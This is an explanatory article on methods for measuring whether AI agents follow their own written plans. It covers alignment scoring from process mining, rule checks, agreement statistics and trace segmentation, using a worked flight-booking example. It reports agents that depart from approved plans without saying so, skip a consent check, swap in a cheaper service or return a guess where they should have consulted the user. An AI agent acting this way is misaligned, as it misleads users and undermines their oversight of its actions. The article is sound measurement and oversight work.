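# Measuring how closely AI agents follow their own plans

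## Plans, execution traces and the ways they can differ

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Many agents write a plan, a short list of intended steps, before acting. The software records every action and its result in time order, and this record is called the execution trace. To measure how closely an agent follows its own plan, researchers compare the plan with the trace and count where they agree. They call the result plan adherence or plan compliance, among other names, and their methods can give quite different numbers for the same run.

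### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way. The program sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a function, command or other program with particular arguments, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder. If the model returns a tool call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. Because the model usually generates some reasoning text between calls, researchers often call this a loop of reasoning, action and observation, where the observation is the tool's output.

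One request can trigger hundreds of tool calls, and the trace of those calls is easy to obtain. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, saves each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The agent's reasoning is harder to use as evidence. In the Codex records that Bolin prints, a reasoning entry contains a short summary and an encrypted block, while the tool calls and their outputs appear in full. This is one practical reason to compare a plan with the tool calls rather than the reasoning.

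### Where the plan appears

Some agents present the plan as a message for the user to approve. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes Claude Code's plan mode, in which the model reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan. In most kinds of session, the model cannot edit the source code until the user approves the plan. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes nearly the same feature in that company's coding agent.

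The plan can also be a running to-do list. Codex gives its model a tool named update_plan for writing and revising the plan, which therefore appears in the trace as a tool call. Claude Code has comparable tools, with items that move from pending to in progress to completed. The model sets these statuses itself, so a "completed" item is not independent evidence that the work was done. According to Anthropic's *Todo tracking*, only Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models now get these tools by default, and newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list. Measuring adherence on a newer Claude model may therefore require switching the list back on.

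Developers can also write the plan themselves and put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user request. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents whose system prompt told them to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch it and validate the patch. Because the agent did not write this plan, comparing its actions with the plan is closer to a test of instruction-following. Liu and colleagues stress that such a plan is only advisory, since no software enforces it. They also suspect that it loses influence as error messages and file contents accumulate in the prompt. Anthropic similarly warns that when Claude Code summarizes a long conversation, detailed instructions from early on may be lost.

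### Why people want the measure

A user who approves a plan relies on it to predict the agent's actions. In Claude Code, one of the approval options also switches the session to auto mode, which removes the routine prompt before each edit. Instead, a second model screens for actions that go beyond the request, involve unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to result from hostile content. A departure from the plan that looks harmless may not trigger any of these checks.

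Users complain about such departures. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and extracted 6,623 reports of agents handling delegated work in ways their users had not expected. In 763 of these reports (11.5%), the agent departed from the expected or approved course. Only running on without progress and ignoring explicit instructions were more common. The researchers paraphrased one complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else."

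These counts of complaints don't measure how often agents stray. Mittal and colleagues presented concrete scenarios to 73 experienced users, and how often those users had met each failure was practically unrelated to its ranking on Reddit. The users also rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice, which is perhaps a better argument for automatic measurement than the number of complaints.

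Reading the plan carefully may not be enough protection either. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an assistant that planned and then carried out simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights. Letting people edit the plan or supervise the execution did not align their trust with the assistant's actual correctness, and the researchers suspect that plausible plans misled them. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is long out of date, so we can infer little about current agents from its error rates, but the persuasiveness of a tidy plan seems less likely to have changed.

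### A travel booking, planned and carried out

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight. The agent writes a plan of five steps and then makes five tool calls.

| Position | Plan | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search flights | Search flights |
| 2 | Compare prices | Read the calendar |
| 3 | Check the refund policy | Compare prices |
| 4 | Book by card | Book with points |
| 5 | Email the itinerary | Email the itinerary |

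Comparing row by row would find only two matches, because the calendar call pushes the price comparison down a row. The comparison needs an alignment, which pairs plan steps with tool calls and marks the steps and calls left unpaired. Here the flight search, the price comparison and the email each have a match.

The rest are mismatches of different kinds. The refund check is a skipped step, which is a plan step with no corresponding action in the trace. The calendar reading is an unannounced call, since it corresponds to no plan step. The booking is a substituted step because the agent used a different booking method from the one in the plan.

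Two fractions summarise the comparison. Coverage is the share of plan steps that have a matching action in the trace, and the announced share is the share of tool calls that correspond to a plan step. If the points booking does not count as a match for "book by card", both are 3/5, but the two can differ. An agent that stopped after comparing prices would have a coverage of 2/5 and an announced share of 2/3. One that finished the job but made five extra weather lookups would still have a coverage of 3/5, while its announced share would fall to 3/10.

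Neither fraction depends on the order of the steps. The three matched steps are in the planned order, but if the agent had sent the email before comparing prices, both fractions would still be 3/5. Detecting such a change requires an order score, which measures how closely the matched steps follow the order in the plan.

A practitioner's blog post, tianpan.co's *Plan-and-Execute Is Marketing, Not Contract* (2026), gives more serious examples but no data on how common they are. One agent's plan names version 2 of a search service, but the agent uses the cheaper version 1. Another plans to verify a customer's consent record before sending a message, then treats consent as implied and skips the check. A third is supposed to consult the user when a lookup comes back empty, but instead calls a fallback tool and returns a guess. This differs from replanning, which is an explicit revision of the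 plan during execution, because the third agent has in effect changed its plan without recording the change.

### Fidelity, plan quality and success

Whether an agent followed its plan, whether the plan was good, and whether the user got what they asked for are separate questions. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores plan adherence, plan quality and goal fulfilment separately. Task success cannot replace the other two measures, because a task can fail when the agent abandons a sound plan or when it faithfully carries out a poor one (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026, *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*).

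A plan to search for flights in the wrong month is poor, but an agent could complete all five of its steps, reach a coverage of 5/5 and buy a useless ticket.

Agents can also succeed when they depart from the plan. Liu and colleagues looked at software bugs that a model failed to fix under the standard plan but fixed when the plan was removed from its prompt. With the plan, the model tried to reproduce the bug first, wrote a faulty test, and then tried a series of patches that failed the test. Without it, the model skipped the reproduction and produced a correct patch. The successful run would lose marks against the standard plan for skipping a step that the failed run had carried out. Liu and colleagues caution that the model may have memorised the fix from its training data.

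A fidelity score is best read as measuring how well the plan predicted the agent's actions. Even a perfect score doesn't show that the plan caused them, because the agent might have acted the same way with no plan in its prompt.

### Four decisions behind every score

Every method must specify which version of the plan counts after a revision, what a step is, what counts as a match, and how to weight mismatches. In the travel booking example, the result depends heavily on each of these choices.

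Suppose the card payment fails and the agent writes a revised plan that ends in a booking paid for with points. Coverage is 3/5 against the original plan and 4/5 against the revised one. Jia and colleagues accept replanned steps as part of the plan. This is fair to an agent that adapts to events, but the user approved the first version. An agent free to rewrite its plan could score perfectly while doing little that the user expected. As a partial remedy, tianpan.co proposes treating a departure as authorised only if the agent logs a revision with a stated reason.

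The size of a step also affects the scores, even when the agent's conduct is the same. If the flight search takes three calls, the trace has seven calls, five of which serve a planned step, and the announced share rises from 3/5 to 5/7. If the plan instead merges the search and the price comparison into "find the cheapest flight", two of its four steps match and coverage drops to 1/2.

Both fractions depend on how calls are matched to plan steps. If both kinds of booking go through one tool, with the payment method as an argument, comparing only tool names counts the points booking as a match and gives 4/5 for both fractions. Comparing arguments as well gives 3/5. A person, a set of rules or another model has to decide whether a call does what the step describes when the plan is free text.

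The two fractions count every mismatch equally, although reading a calendar is probably harmless and skipping the refund check could cost the traveller the whole fare. To score each run against a reference sequence of actions, He and colleagues used both an exact match and a looser match that allowed harmless extras such as an additional search. The rule-based check that Oota and colleagues use also allows extra actions between planned steps, whereas Liu and colleagues lower the score for kinds of action that are not in the plan. Researchers in process mining, a field that compares event records with models of the intended process, assign each mismatch a penalty and look for the alignment with the lowest total. Whichever weighting is used, it seems wise to report skipped steps and unannounced calls separately, as tianpan.co recommends, because a single total doesn't show which of them went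 up.

### Precision, recall and agreement beyond chance

Researchers also need to check a method's output, usually against human annotators' labels. For example, they can have an automatic checker and a person each label the same 100 plan steps as skipped or carried out, then compare the labels.

| | Person: skipped | Person: carried out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker: skipped | 15 | 10 | 25 |
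| Checker: carried out | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the checker's alarms that the person confirms, here 15/25 or 0.60. Recall is the share of skipped steps, according to the person's labels, that the checker catches, here 15/20 or 0.75. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.67 here.

The checker and the person agree on 85 of the 100 steps. That sounds impressive until one considers a checker that never raises an alarm, which would agree with the person on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own overall rate of "skipped" labels:

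kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Both would answer "skipped" by chance on 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 of the steps and "carried out" on 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, so p_e is 0.65 and kappa is 0.20/0.35, or about 0.57. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and the checker that never answers "skipped" gets 0. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two raters.

Mittal and colleagues report all three measures for their Reddit work. Their two human annotators reached an average kappa of 0.71 across categories, and the classifier scored a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.66 against the labels the annotators agreed on. The researchers had set the classifier to avoid false alarms, even though this meant missing about a third of the cases. The recall figure is less reliable than the precision figure because it depends on posts the classifier did not flag, and only 25 of the 95 posts in the test were a random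 sample.

Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the labels were pooled and reassigned at random. In the example, D_o is 0.15 and D_e is about 0.35, which again gives roughly 0.57. Alpha has the advantage of handling any number of raters, missing labels, and graded scores where a gap between 0 and 3 should count for more than a gap between 2 and 3.

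Jia and colleagues treat repeated runs of one judge, a language model prompted to score a trace, as their raters. Their alpha is easy to misread because it measures only whether the judge gives the same score each time. A judge that made the same mistakes on every run would get an alpha of 1.

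## Lowest-cost alignment, a method from process mining

Companies needed to compare prescribed procedures with records of what their staff did long before language-model agents existed. Conformance checking, the branch of process mining that does this, compares an event log, such as the time-stamped steps of expense claims, with a process model, a formal description of the permitted sequences of activities. For an agent, the plan replaces the process model and the execution trace replaces the log.

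### Rules, token replay and alignments

*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) divides the main techniques into three families. A rule-based check derives rules from the process model and tests each one against the trace. A rule might limit how often an activity occurs or require one activity to follow another. The score depends on the share of rules that the trace breaks. In the travel booking from the previous section, the agent breaks the rule "check the refund policy before booking".

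Token replay uses a diagram of the process in which each activity consumes a token from the activity before it and produces one for the next. If the trace contains an activity whose token is missing, the software adds the token and continues. At the end, it counts the tokens it added and the tokens left over. Rozinat and van der Aalst developed an early version of this method in *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior*.

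Van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen write in *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis* that this tends to make the score too high, because surplus tokens let the diagram accept too much. Suppose the replay of the travel booking ignores the calendar call and the points booking, which are not in the plan. The email then needs one missing token, and the price comparison leaves one behind. With 2 faulty tokens out of 8 consumed or produced, the score is 0.75, although the agent carried out only three of the five planned steps as written.

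Alignments are the third family, and Rehse and colleagues call them the state of the art.

### Moves, costs and fitness

An alignment compares the trace with a permitted sequence, stepping through both using three kinds of move. A synchronous move advances both by the same activity. A log-only move advances only the trace, which means the agent made an unannounced call. A model-only move advances only the permitted sequence, which means the agent skipped a step. Each move has a cost, usually 0 for a synchronous move and 1 for the others, and the best alignment has the lowest total cost.

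Write the travel plan as A B C D E and the trace as A X B S E, where X is the calendar call and S is the booking with points. If only identical activities may pair up, the best alignment costs 4:

| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | A | X | B | – | – | S | E |
| Plan | A | – | B | C | D | – | E |
| Cost | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Van der Aalst and colleagues turn this cost into a fitness score between 0 and 1:

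fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment) / (worst-case cost)

In the worst case, no steps match, and the alignment has five log-only moves and five model-only moves. Fitness is therefore 1 − 4/10 = 0.6.

When the plan is a single fixed sequence, software can find the cheapest alignment by dynamic programming, which solves small versions of the problem and reuses the answers. Let D(i, j) be the lowest cost of aligning the first i plan steps with the first j calls. Then D(i, 0) = i, D(0, j) = j, and every other entry is the smallest of:

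- D(i−1, j) + 1, which skips plan step i
- D(i, j−1) + 1, which leaves call j unannounced
- D(i−1, j−1), available only if step i and call j are the same

| Plan \ Trace | start | A | X | B | S | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

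The bottom right entry is the total cost, and following the choices back from there to the start recovers the alignment. A plan of 12 steps and a trace of 300 calls need only about 4,000 entries. *A comparative analysis of progressive multiple sequence alignment approaches* (2015) describes a very similar method, by Needleman and Wunsch, that biologists use to compare protein and DNA sequences.

With these costs, fitness equals the harmonic mean of coverage and the announced share if both count only matches in the planned order. For m plan steps and n calls with k such matches, the cost is m + n − 2k and fitness is 2k/(m + n). The agent that made five extra weather lookups had a coverage of 3/5 and an announced share of 3/10, so its fitness is 0.4.

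Order affects this score. If the agent had sent the email before comparing prices, only two steps would still match in order, and fitness would fall from 0.6 to 0.4. An alignment has no move for "done at the wrong time", so it records the misplaced step as one skipped step plus one unannounced call. Someone reading only the counts would conclude that the agent never did the step.

The costs can differ. Van der Aalst and colleagues note that skipping a payment may need a much higher cost than skipping a minor check. If missing the refund check costs 5, the best alignment costs 8, the worst case costs 14, and fitness drops to 0.43.

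Fitness can also be high when few cases follow the procedure exactly. Van der Aalst and colleagues illustrate this with 1,391 reimbursement cases and a process model that permits only one sequence of steps. Only 455 cases, just under a third, followed that sequence completely, but the fitness was 0.8 because most of the others shared several steps with it.

### When a substitution is allowed

Exact matching treats the points booking as two separate faults, a skipped card booking and an unannounced call. To record it as a substituted step, the software needs a fourth option that pairs two different activities at some cost. If every substitution costs 1, the best total falls to 3, but three alignments reach it:

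| Pairing | Skipped | Unannounced | Substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| X replaces B, B replaces C, S replaces D | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X is unannounced, C is skipped, S replaces D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X is unannounced, S replaces C, D is skipped | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A person would choose the second row. In the first, the agent's price comparison counts as a substitute for the refund check, and no step counts as skipped. Both rows have the same total cost, so the reported counts may depend on which option the program tries first.

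The counts depend on the substitution cost. Below 1, the alignment with three substitutions has the lowest total cost. Between 1 and 2, the best alignment has one fault of each kind, and above 2 the program never substitutes. Fitness also depends on the denominator. The formula above assumes that unlike activities are never paired. With a substitution cost of 1, two sequences of five activities are at most 5 apart. The distance of 3 gives a fitness of 0.4 if we divide by 5, compared with 0.7 if we divide by 10.

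*History-based Construction of Log-Process Alignments for Conformance Checking* (Alizadeh, de Leoni and Zannone) uses the history of the process to work out what really went wrong. This might help with an agent that runs the same task many times, but a plan written for a single request has no such history.

A better remedy for a one-off plan is to make the cost depend on how similar the activities are. Van der Aalst and colleagues suggest a cost of 0.8 for confusing a thorough examination of a claim with a casual one, since the two are partly interchangeable. If we apply 0.8 to the two kinds of booking and forbid all other substitutions, the second row of the table has the lowest cost, 2.8, with no ties.

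The cost function has to give unrelated pairs a high cost as well as giving the similar pair a low one. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses an edit distance that assigns 0.5 to the right tool with different arguments and 1 to a different tool. Under this distance, if both kinds of booking go through one tool, the first and second rows still tie, now at 2.5.

### Judging similarity from text

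Van der Aalst and colleagues assume that the log and the process model use known, related labels. But an agent's plan might contain the sentence "check the refund policy" while the trace contains a call to a general web-fetching tool. One way to match the two is to compare their sentence embeddings. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings.

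A program still has to decide which items to pair. *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a benchmark in which models create tools, embeds each tool's name and arguments, then uses maximum-weight bipartite matching to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The benchmark counts a pair as correct only if its similarity reaches a fixed threshold.

Such matching ignores order. *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (2024), which introduced the WorFBench benchmark, adds a second stage that finds the longest sequence of matched steps in a valid order. *ComfyUI-R1* (2025) uses the same scoring and describes this stage as finding a longest increasing subsequence. Suppose the agent emails the itinerary early, giving the trace A X E B S, and the matcher accepts S for D. The matched plan steps then occur in the order 1, 5, 2, 4. The longest increasing subsequence is 1, 2, 4, so three of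 the four matches are in order.

WorFBench compares a generated plan with a reference plan, so it does not measure whether an agent carried the plan out, though the same calculation would work equally well on a trace. *GABench* (2026) comes closer to measuring execution because it scores the tools an agent actually selected. It uses the longest common subsequence of the agent's tool sequence and a reference sequence. When labels must match exactly, this finds the same matches as the alignment above.

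Embeddings can also hide substitutions in a plan. "Book by card" and "book with points" are similar enough that a lenient threshold might count them as a match. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark for Ambiguity- and Infeasibility-Aware Instruction-to-Plan Grounding* (2026) describes a metric for robot instructions in Persian that splits each step into a verb and its nouns and multiplies their similarities. A poor match on either part should then lower the score. However, the metric gives a correctly matched one-step plan no credit for order, and part of it fails with an error on steps such as "put the bread and the milk in the fridge".

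A language model can do the matching instead. In *PSPA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate smartphones, a model aligns each trace with a graph of the task. On 100 traces, it agreed with human annotators 93% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. This agreement is strong, but the model and the annotators worked from a prepared checklist, which is probably easier to match to a trace than an agent's own loosely worded plan.

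### Branches, loops and flexible order

A plan can permit more than one sequence. If the plan is "book by card, or with points if the card fails", the software compares the trace with both versions and keeps the alignment with the lower cost. The points booking now matches, so the cost falls to 2 and fitness rises to 0.8. A loop such as "repeat the search until the fare is under 200 euros" permits infinitely many sequences, so the software cannot list them all. Process-mining tools instead search for the shortest path through the combined states of the trace and the process model, commonly with an algorithm called A*.

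This search can become slow. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (Schwanen and van der Aalst, 2026) studies process trees, which describe a process as nested sequences, choices, loops and parallel blocks. If each activity occurs only once in the tree, an algorithm can find the best alignment in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate. If activities can recur, the problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast in every case. The search is unlikely to be slow for a short to-do list, but it might be for a long plan that uses the same tool in many places.

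Steps that can happen in any order add to the difficulty, since ten such steps permit more than 3.6 million sequences. Partial-order alignments keep only the necessary dependencies, such as the refund check preceding the booking, and leave the order otherwise open. *FoldA* (2025) computes these alignments from an "unfolding" of the process diagram that preserves the dependencies. Siddiqui (2025), in *Computing Alignments for Partially-ordered Traces Through Petri Net Unfoldings*, applies a similar approach to traces whose events are not fully ordered, and reports that it handles highly parallel processes well. The approach would suit agents that issue several tool calls at once.

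Flexible plans also make a high fitness score easier to get. If a plan allowed any step at any time, every trace built from its steps would score perfectly. Van der Aalst and colleagues therefore add a measure called precision, which differs from the precision of a classifier. It is the number of next activities that occurred in a given situation divided by the number the process model would have allowed, averaged over every point in the log. One very permissive model of the reimbursement process had a fitness of 1 and a precision of only 0.41.

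### Alignment as a training reward

*Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses fitness and precision to train language models on mathematics. A separate model labels each reasoning step of a student model and a stronger teacher model with one of 20 activities, such as "Recall Definition" or "Apply Theorem". An algorithm builds a small process model from the student's sequence and aligns the teacher's sequence with it. Training adds the harmonic mean of fitness and precision to the usual reward for a correct answer. Since the process model comes from the student here, a log-only move means that the student left out a step that the teacher took.

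On all five main tests, training the student on fitness and precision together did as well as or better than training it on either one alone. With fitness alone, the student wrote longer reasoning, which makes it less likely to miss a teacher's step, while with precision alone it wrote shorter reasoning.

The effect of the extra reward depended on the training method. It raised the average score on those tests from 19.9 to 22.5 with GRPO, but lowered it from 22.3 to 20.8 with PPO. The largest gain came with GSPO, where Lee and colleagues report a rise from 17.2 to 32.5. However, the 32.5 is an average over all seven tests, including two they meant to exclude because the models may have seen the questions in training. On the five tests used for the 17.2, their scores average 30.7, which is still a large improvement.

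Replacing the teacher with weaker models made little difference to the student, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters more than whether the teacher's answer is right. Alignment was possible only after a language model had translated free text into a fixed set of labels, and this practical point may be the most useful lesson for measuring plan adherence. The method compares one piece of reasoning with another, so it does not show whether a model acts as it reasons.

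### Temporal rules over tool calls

In AgentLTL, another rule-based method, Elkoussy and Perez write rules in a form of linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time. One example rule requires a citation call at some point after every search call. Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is 1 minus the broken rules' share of the total weight. The rules cover the choice of branch, the arguments, the number of calls, the order of the whole sequence and the order of particular pairs.

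Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure that required between 2 and 50 calls to simple arithmetic tools. The prompt supplied the procedure, so the test measures how closely models follow a plan they did not write. Average compliance ranged from 0.60 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 0.91 for Qwen3.5-397B. Every model scored lowest on checks of the order of the whole sequence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 15% of those checks but gave the right answer in 94% of runs, so a test of final answers would have missed nearly all of its departures from the procedure. Elkoussy and Perez attribute some violations to models running calls in parallel when the procedure required them one at a time.

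An advantage of rules is that software can enforce them during a run. It can block a booking that comes before the refund check, although it has to wait until the run ends to determine that the agent failed to email the itinerary. When Elkoussy and Perez blocked calls that broke a rule and gave the agent a warning, compliance rose for five of the seven models and fell slightly for the other two, which already scored well.

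They also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with compliance as half of its reward. Its share of correct answers on the full benchmark rose from 13% to 57%, and its compliance rose from 0.56 to 0.78. The other half of the reward depended on correct answers and the edit distance to a reference trace, so rewarding compliance may not account for all of the improvement.

An alignment accounts for every call and every step, whereas a rule check ignores any call that no rule mentions. The calendar reading would pass unless a rule forbade it or limited the number of calls. Partial credit is also harder to give with rules. The travel booking fails a rule that A, B, C, D and E must all occur in order, just as an agent that did nothing would. Adding rules for pairs of steps allows some partial credit, but one misplaced call can then break several rules. In the AgentLTL results, pair rules accounted for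 55% to 77% of the weighted loss.

Someone also has to write the rules. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) automates this for manuals of up to about 16,600 words. A language model turns part of a manual into checks that particular calls occur, do not occur or occur in a certain order. Separately, it writes a formal description of what the manual permits. A logic solver then searches for traces of up to 16 calls that satisfy one version and violate the other, and a repair loop tries to fix each conflict. Of 703 generated test cases, 285 passed this process and a final human review. The process can still miss an error that appears in both versions, though Anand and colleagues found none when they inspected the validated tests.

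MANTRA ran six models on these tests, and 76% of the 10,895 failed checks involved a missing call. AgentLTL found that order was the main weakness, but it classifies failures differently. When a call never happens, MANTRA counts a failed ordering check that refers to it as a missing call, while AgentLTL counts the omission as an ordering failure because it breaks the rule for the whole sequence.

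## Deciding which tool calls belong to which step

The alignments described so far pair each plan step with at most one call, but an agent may need a dozen calls to get through a payment form or may finish several steps with one script. Counting skipped steps and unannounced calls therefore first requires segmentation, which means dividing the trace into groups of calls that each serve one step. Simple rules can often sort a coding agent's commands into phases such as searching and testing, but people or language models usually do the segmentation for mouse clicks, web pages and free-text plans.

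### People linking actions to subgoals

In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people match tool calls to steps by hand for computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The benchmark has 305 tasks, such as producing a spreadsheet, a report and a set of slides that share the same figures. A language model split each task into subgoals, and people corrected the lists. Each subgoal had to involve a single application and be something an agent either completes or doesn't. The researchers left out tasks whose subgoals did not depend on one another in sequence.

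These subgoals come from the task, not from the agent's plan, so an agent could follow a sensible plan exactly and still miss some of them because it took another route. The results therefore measure progress through the task's subgoals rather than adherence to a plan, though the labelling method would work just as well on a plan's steps.

For every action, annotators recorded which subgoal it was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the action made visible progress and whether it completed the subgoal. A single task took 5 to 20 hours. The average task had 9.2 subgoals and the average run 55.1 actions, and the subgoals fared as follows:

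| What happened to the subgoal | Share of subgoals | Average actions spent |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 65.3% | 6.2 |
| Progress made, not completed | 8.4% | 18.7 |
| Feasible and attempted, no progress | 1.1% | 10.5 |
| Attempted, not feasible | 2.0% | 18.8 |
| Never attempted | 23.1% | – |

Coverage is 65.3% if only completed subgoals count and about 77% if attempted ones count too. These figures come only from the runs that people labelled. When a language model later scored 14 agents on the benchmark, the share of feasible subgoals they completed ranged from 29.0% for Qwen 3.6 27B to 93.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

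In the labelled runs, 98.3% of actions served one subgoal and the other 1.7% served two, three or four. These add up to 100%, so the figures include no actions labelled "None", although annotators could choose that answer. The figures therefore give coverage but not the announced share.

A reviewer labelled each run before seeing the annotator's labels. Cohen's kappa between the two was 0.987 for the targeted subgoal, 0.940 for completion, 0.869 for progress and 0.847 for feasibility. One labelling rule probably contributed to the near-perfect agreement on targets. Annotators could link an action only to the subgoal the previous action had ended on or to the next one in the list, so they rarely had much choice.

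That rule makes sense when each subgoal depends on the one before, but it would distort the score of a plan whose steps can be skipped. In the travel booking from the first section, the agent never checks the refund policy, which is step 3. If we apply the rule literally, we can't link any later calls to steps 4 and 5. The email would no longer match a step, so coverage would fall from 3/5 to 2/5.

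Wang and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace the annotators. They scored each model by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" labels. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, scored 97.0 on the targeted subgoal, close to the human reviewers' 98.4. On progress, it scored 74.7 and the reviewers scored 94.1, so it seems much easier to tell what an action was for than whether it helped.

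### Fixing the plan and checking each outcome

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, avoid most of the segmentation problem by giving the executing model one subgoal at a time, so every action belongs to the subgoal that was active when the model took it. After a batch of actions, a model checks, using a second prompt, whether the subgoal's postcondition holds. A postcondition is what should be true once a step is done, such as a park being selected in a menu.

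The study used 104 tasks on live websites. To separate the quality of the plan from its execution, the researchers gave the agent fixed plans in one condition, with subgoals derived from expert annotations and corrected by hand. These plans averaged about three subgoals, but the main model, gpt-5-nano, completed every subgoal in only 38.5% of them and succeeded at 36.4% of tasks. Subgoal completion, which counts subgoals individually, was higher with these plans than with the model's own free-text plans. Plans the model wrote in PDDL, a formal planning language, came close to the expert ones.

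Plan completion is a much stricter measure than subgoal completion. If an agent completed each of three subgoals 73% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete all three in only 39% of runs. Anyone comparing two published adherence figures needs to know which measure each one uses. GPT-5-nano was a small, cheap model even when it came out in 2025, so its 38.5% is weak evidence of what the best agents can do now.

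The checker also makes mistakes. The researchers reviewed 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 41 (82%). At that rate, if its errors were independent, it would get all three verdicts right on a three-subgoal plan 55% of the time. In the main experiment, gpt-5-nano was both agent and checker, so the same misunderstanding of a page could affect both the action and the verdict on it.

One published trace shows why the outcome needs checking. The subgoal was to select the Great Escape park on the Six Flags website. In the excerpt, the agent searched Google, opened a deals page, went to a list of parks and then tried three times to pick the park from a menu. Five of the eight actions returned "success", but all three attempts to select the park failed. A matcher that checked only for calls to select the park would have matched these failed attempts, whereas the checker correctly determined that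 the postcondition did not hold.

### Assigning calls to steps, or grouping them first

Both studies start from a written list and look for the actions that serve each item. The alternative is to divide the trace into groups of actions without using the plan, describe each group, and then match the descriptions to plan steps. Researchers have developed several methods for grouping, mostly to train agents or give them a memory of past runs.

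Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, describe four ways to group an agent's actions. The two simplest divide a trace into a fixed number of groups or into groups of a fixed size, and can easily split a sub-task between groups. The third measures the model's uncertainty about its next action by the entropy of its probabilities over possible actions, and starts a new group wherever the entropy exceeds a threshold. The theory is that a model is less certain when it has just finished one sub-task and has to choose another. The fourth uses a language model to divide the transcript by apparent purpose.

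*Subgoal-aware Memory Graph for GUI Agent* (Luo, Beechey and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system for phone agents in which a model first marks the boundaries between groups of actions. Each group then gets a statement of its intent, a description of what changed between its first and last screenshots, and a label for whether it succeeded. A plan step could be matched to a group by comparing the step with either the intent or the change.

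The wording of the segmentation prompt largely determines how many segments a run is divided into. *HISR* (Lu, Lin et al., 2026) used GPT-4o to divide runs of household and shopping agents into segments, in order to reward each one during training. Its prompt includes the instruction "Prefer more segments with fewer turns each" and sets a minimum of four segments for household tasks whenever possible. If the plan had three steps, the fourth segment would have to share a step with another segment or count as unannounced work. The requested number of segments therefore affects the score much as the plan's level of detail does.

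Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, needed to turn existing traces into training examples for a planner and an actor. Their prompt contains the rule "Segments must cover every action exactly once consecutively." This is sensible for training data, where no recorded action should go missing, but it would be a poor rule for measuring adherence:

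- Because every action needs a segment, an unannounced call is visible only if it forms a group of its own that matches no step. A single calendar lookup between two flight searches would probably disappear into "find a flight".
- Because each action counts once, no call can serve two steps.
- Because segments are consecutive, an agent that leaves a step and returns to it later produces two separate groups, which the matcher then has to join.

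The judge prompt in OSWorld-Pro has a similar bias. It instructs the model to assign each action at least one subgoal "where possible" and more than one only "sparingly". The first instruction makes unannounced calls harder for the judge to find than they were for the human annotators.

Segment boundaries can vary even when the prompt stays the same. Lu and colleagues show two household runs with almost the same seven actions: walk to an object, take it, walk to the sink, clean it, walk to a container, open it and put the object inside. The walk to the sink is in the same segment as taking the apple in one run, but in the same segment as cleaning the bar of soap in the other. This difference wouldn't affect coverage, but it would change the number of calls counted for each step.

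### A segmenter that has seen the plan

Grouping the calls first, without the plan, takes more work and discards useful information, but a model shown both the plan and the trace may match calls to planned steps whether or not the agent carried out those steps. Suppose the travel agent opens a fare page to compare prices, and the page includes a line about refunds. A model given a plan with the step "check the refund policy" could easily assign the call to that step. Without the plan, it would probably describe the call as comparing prices, and the refund check would go unmatched.

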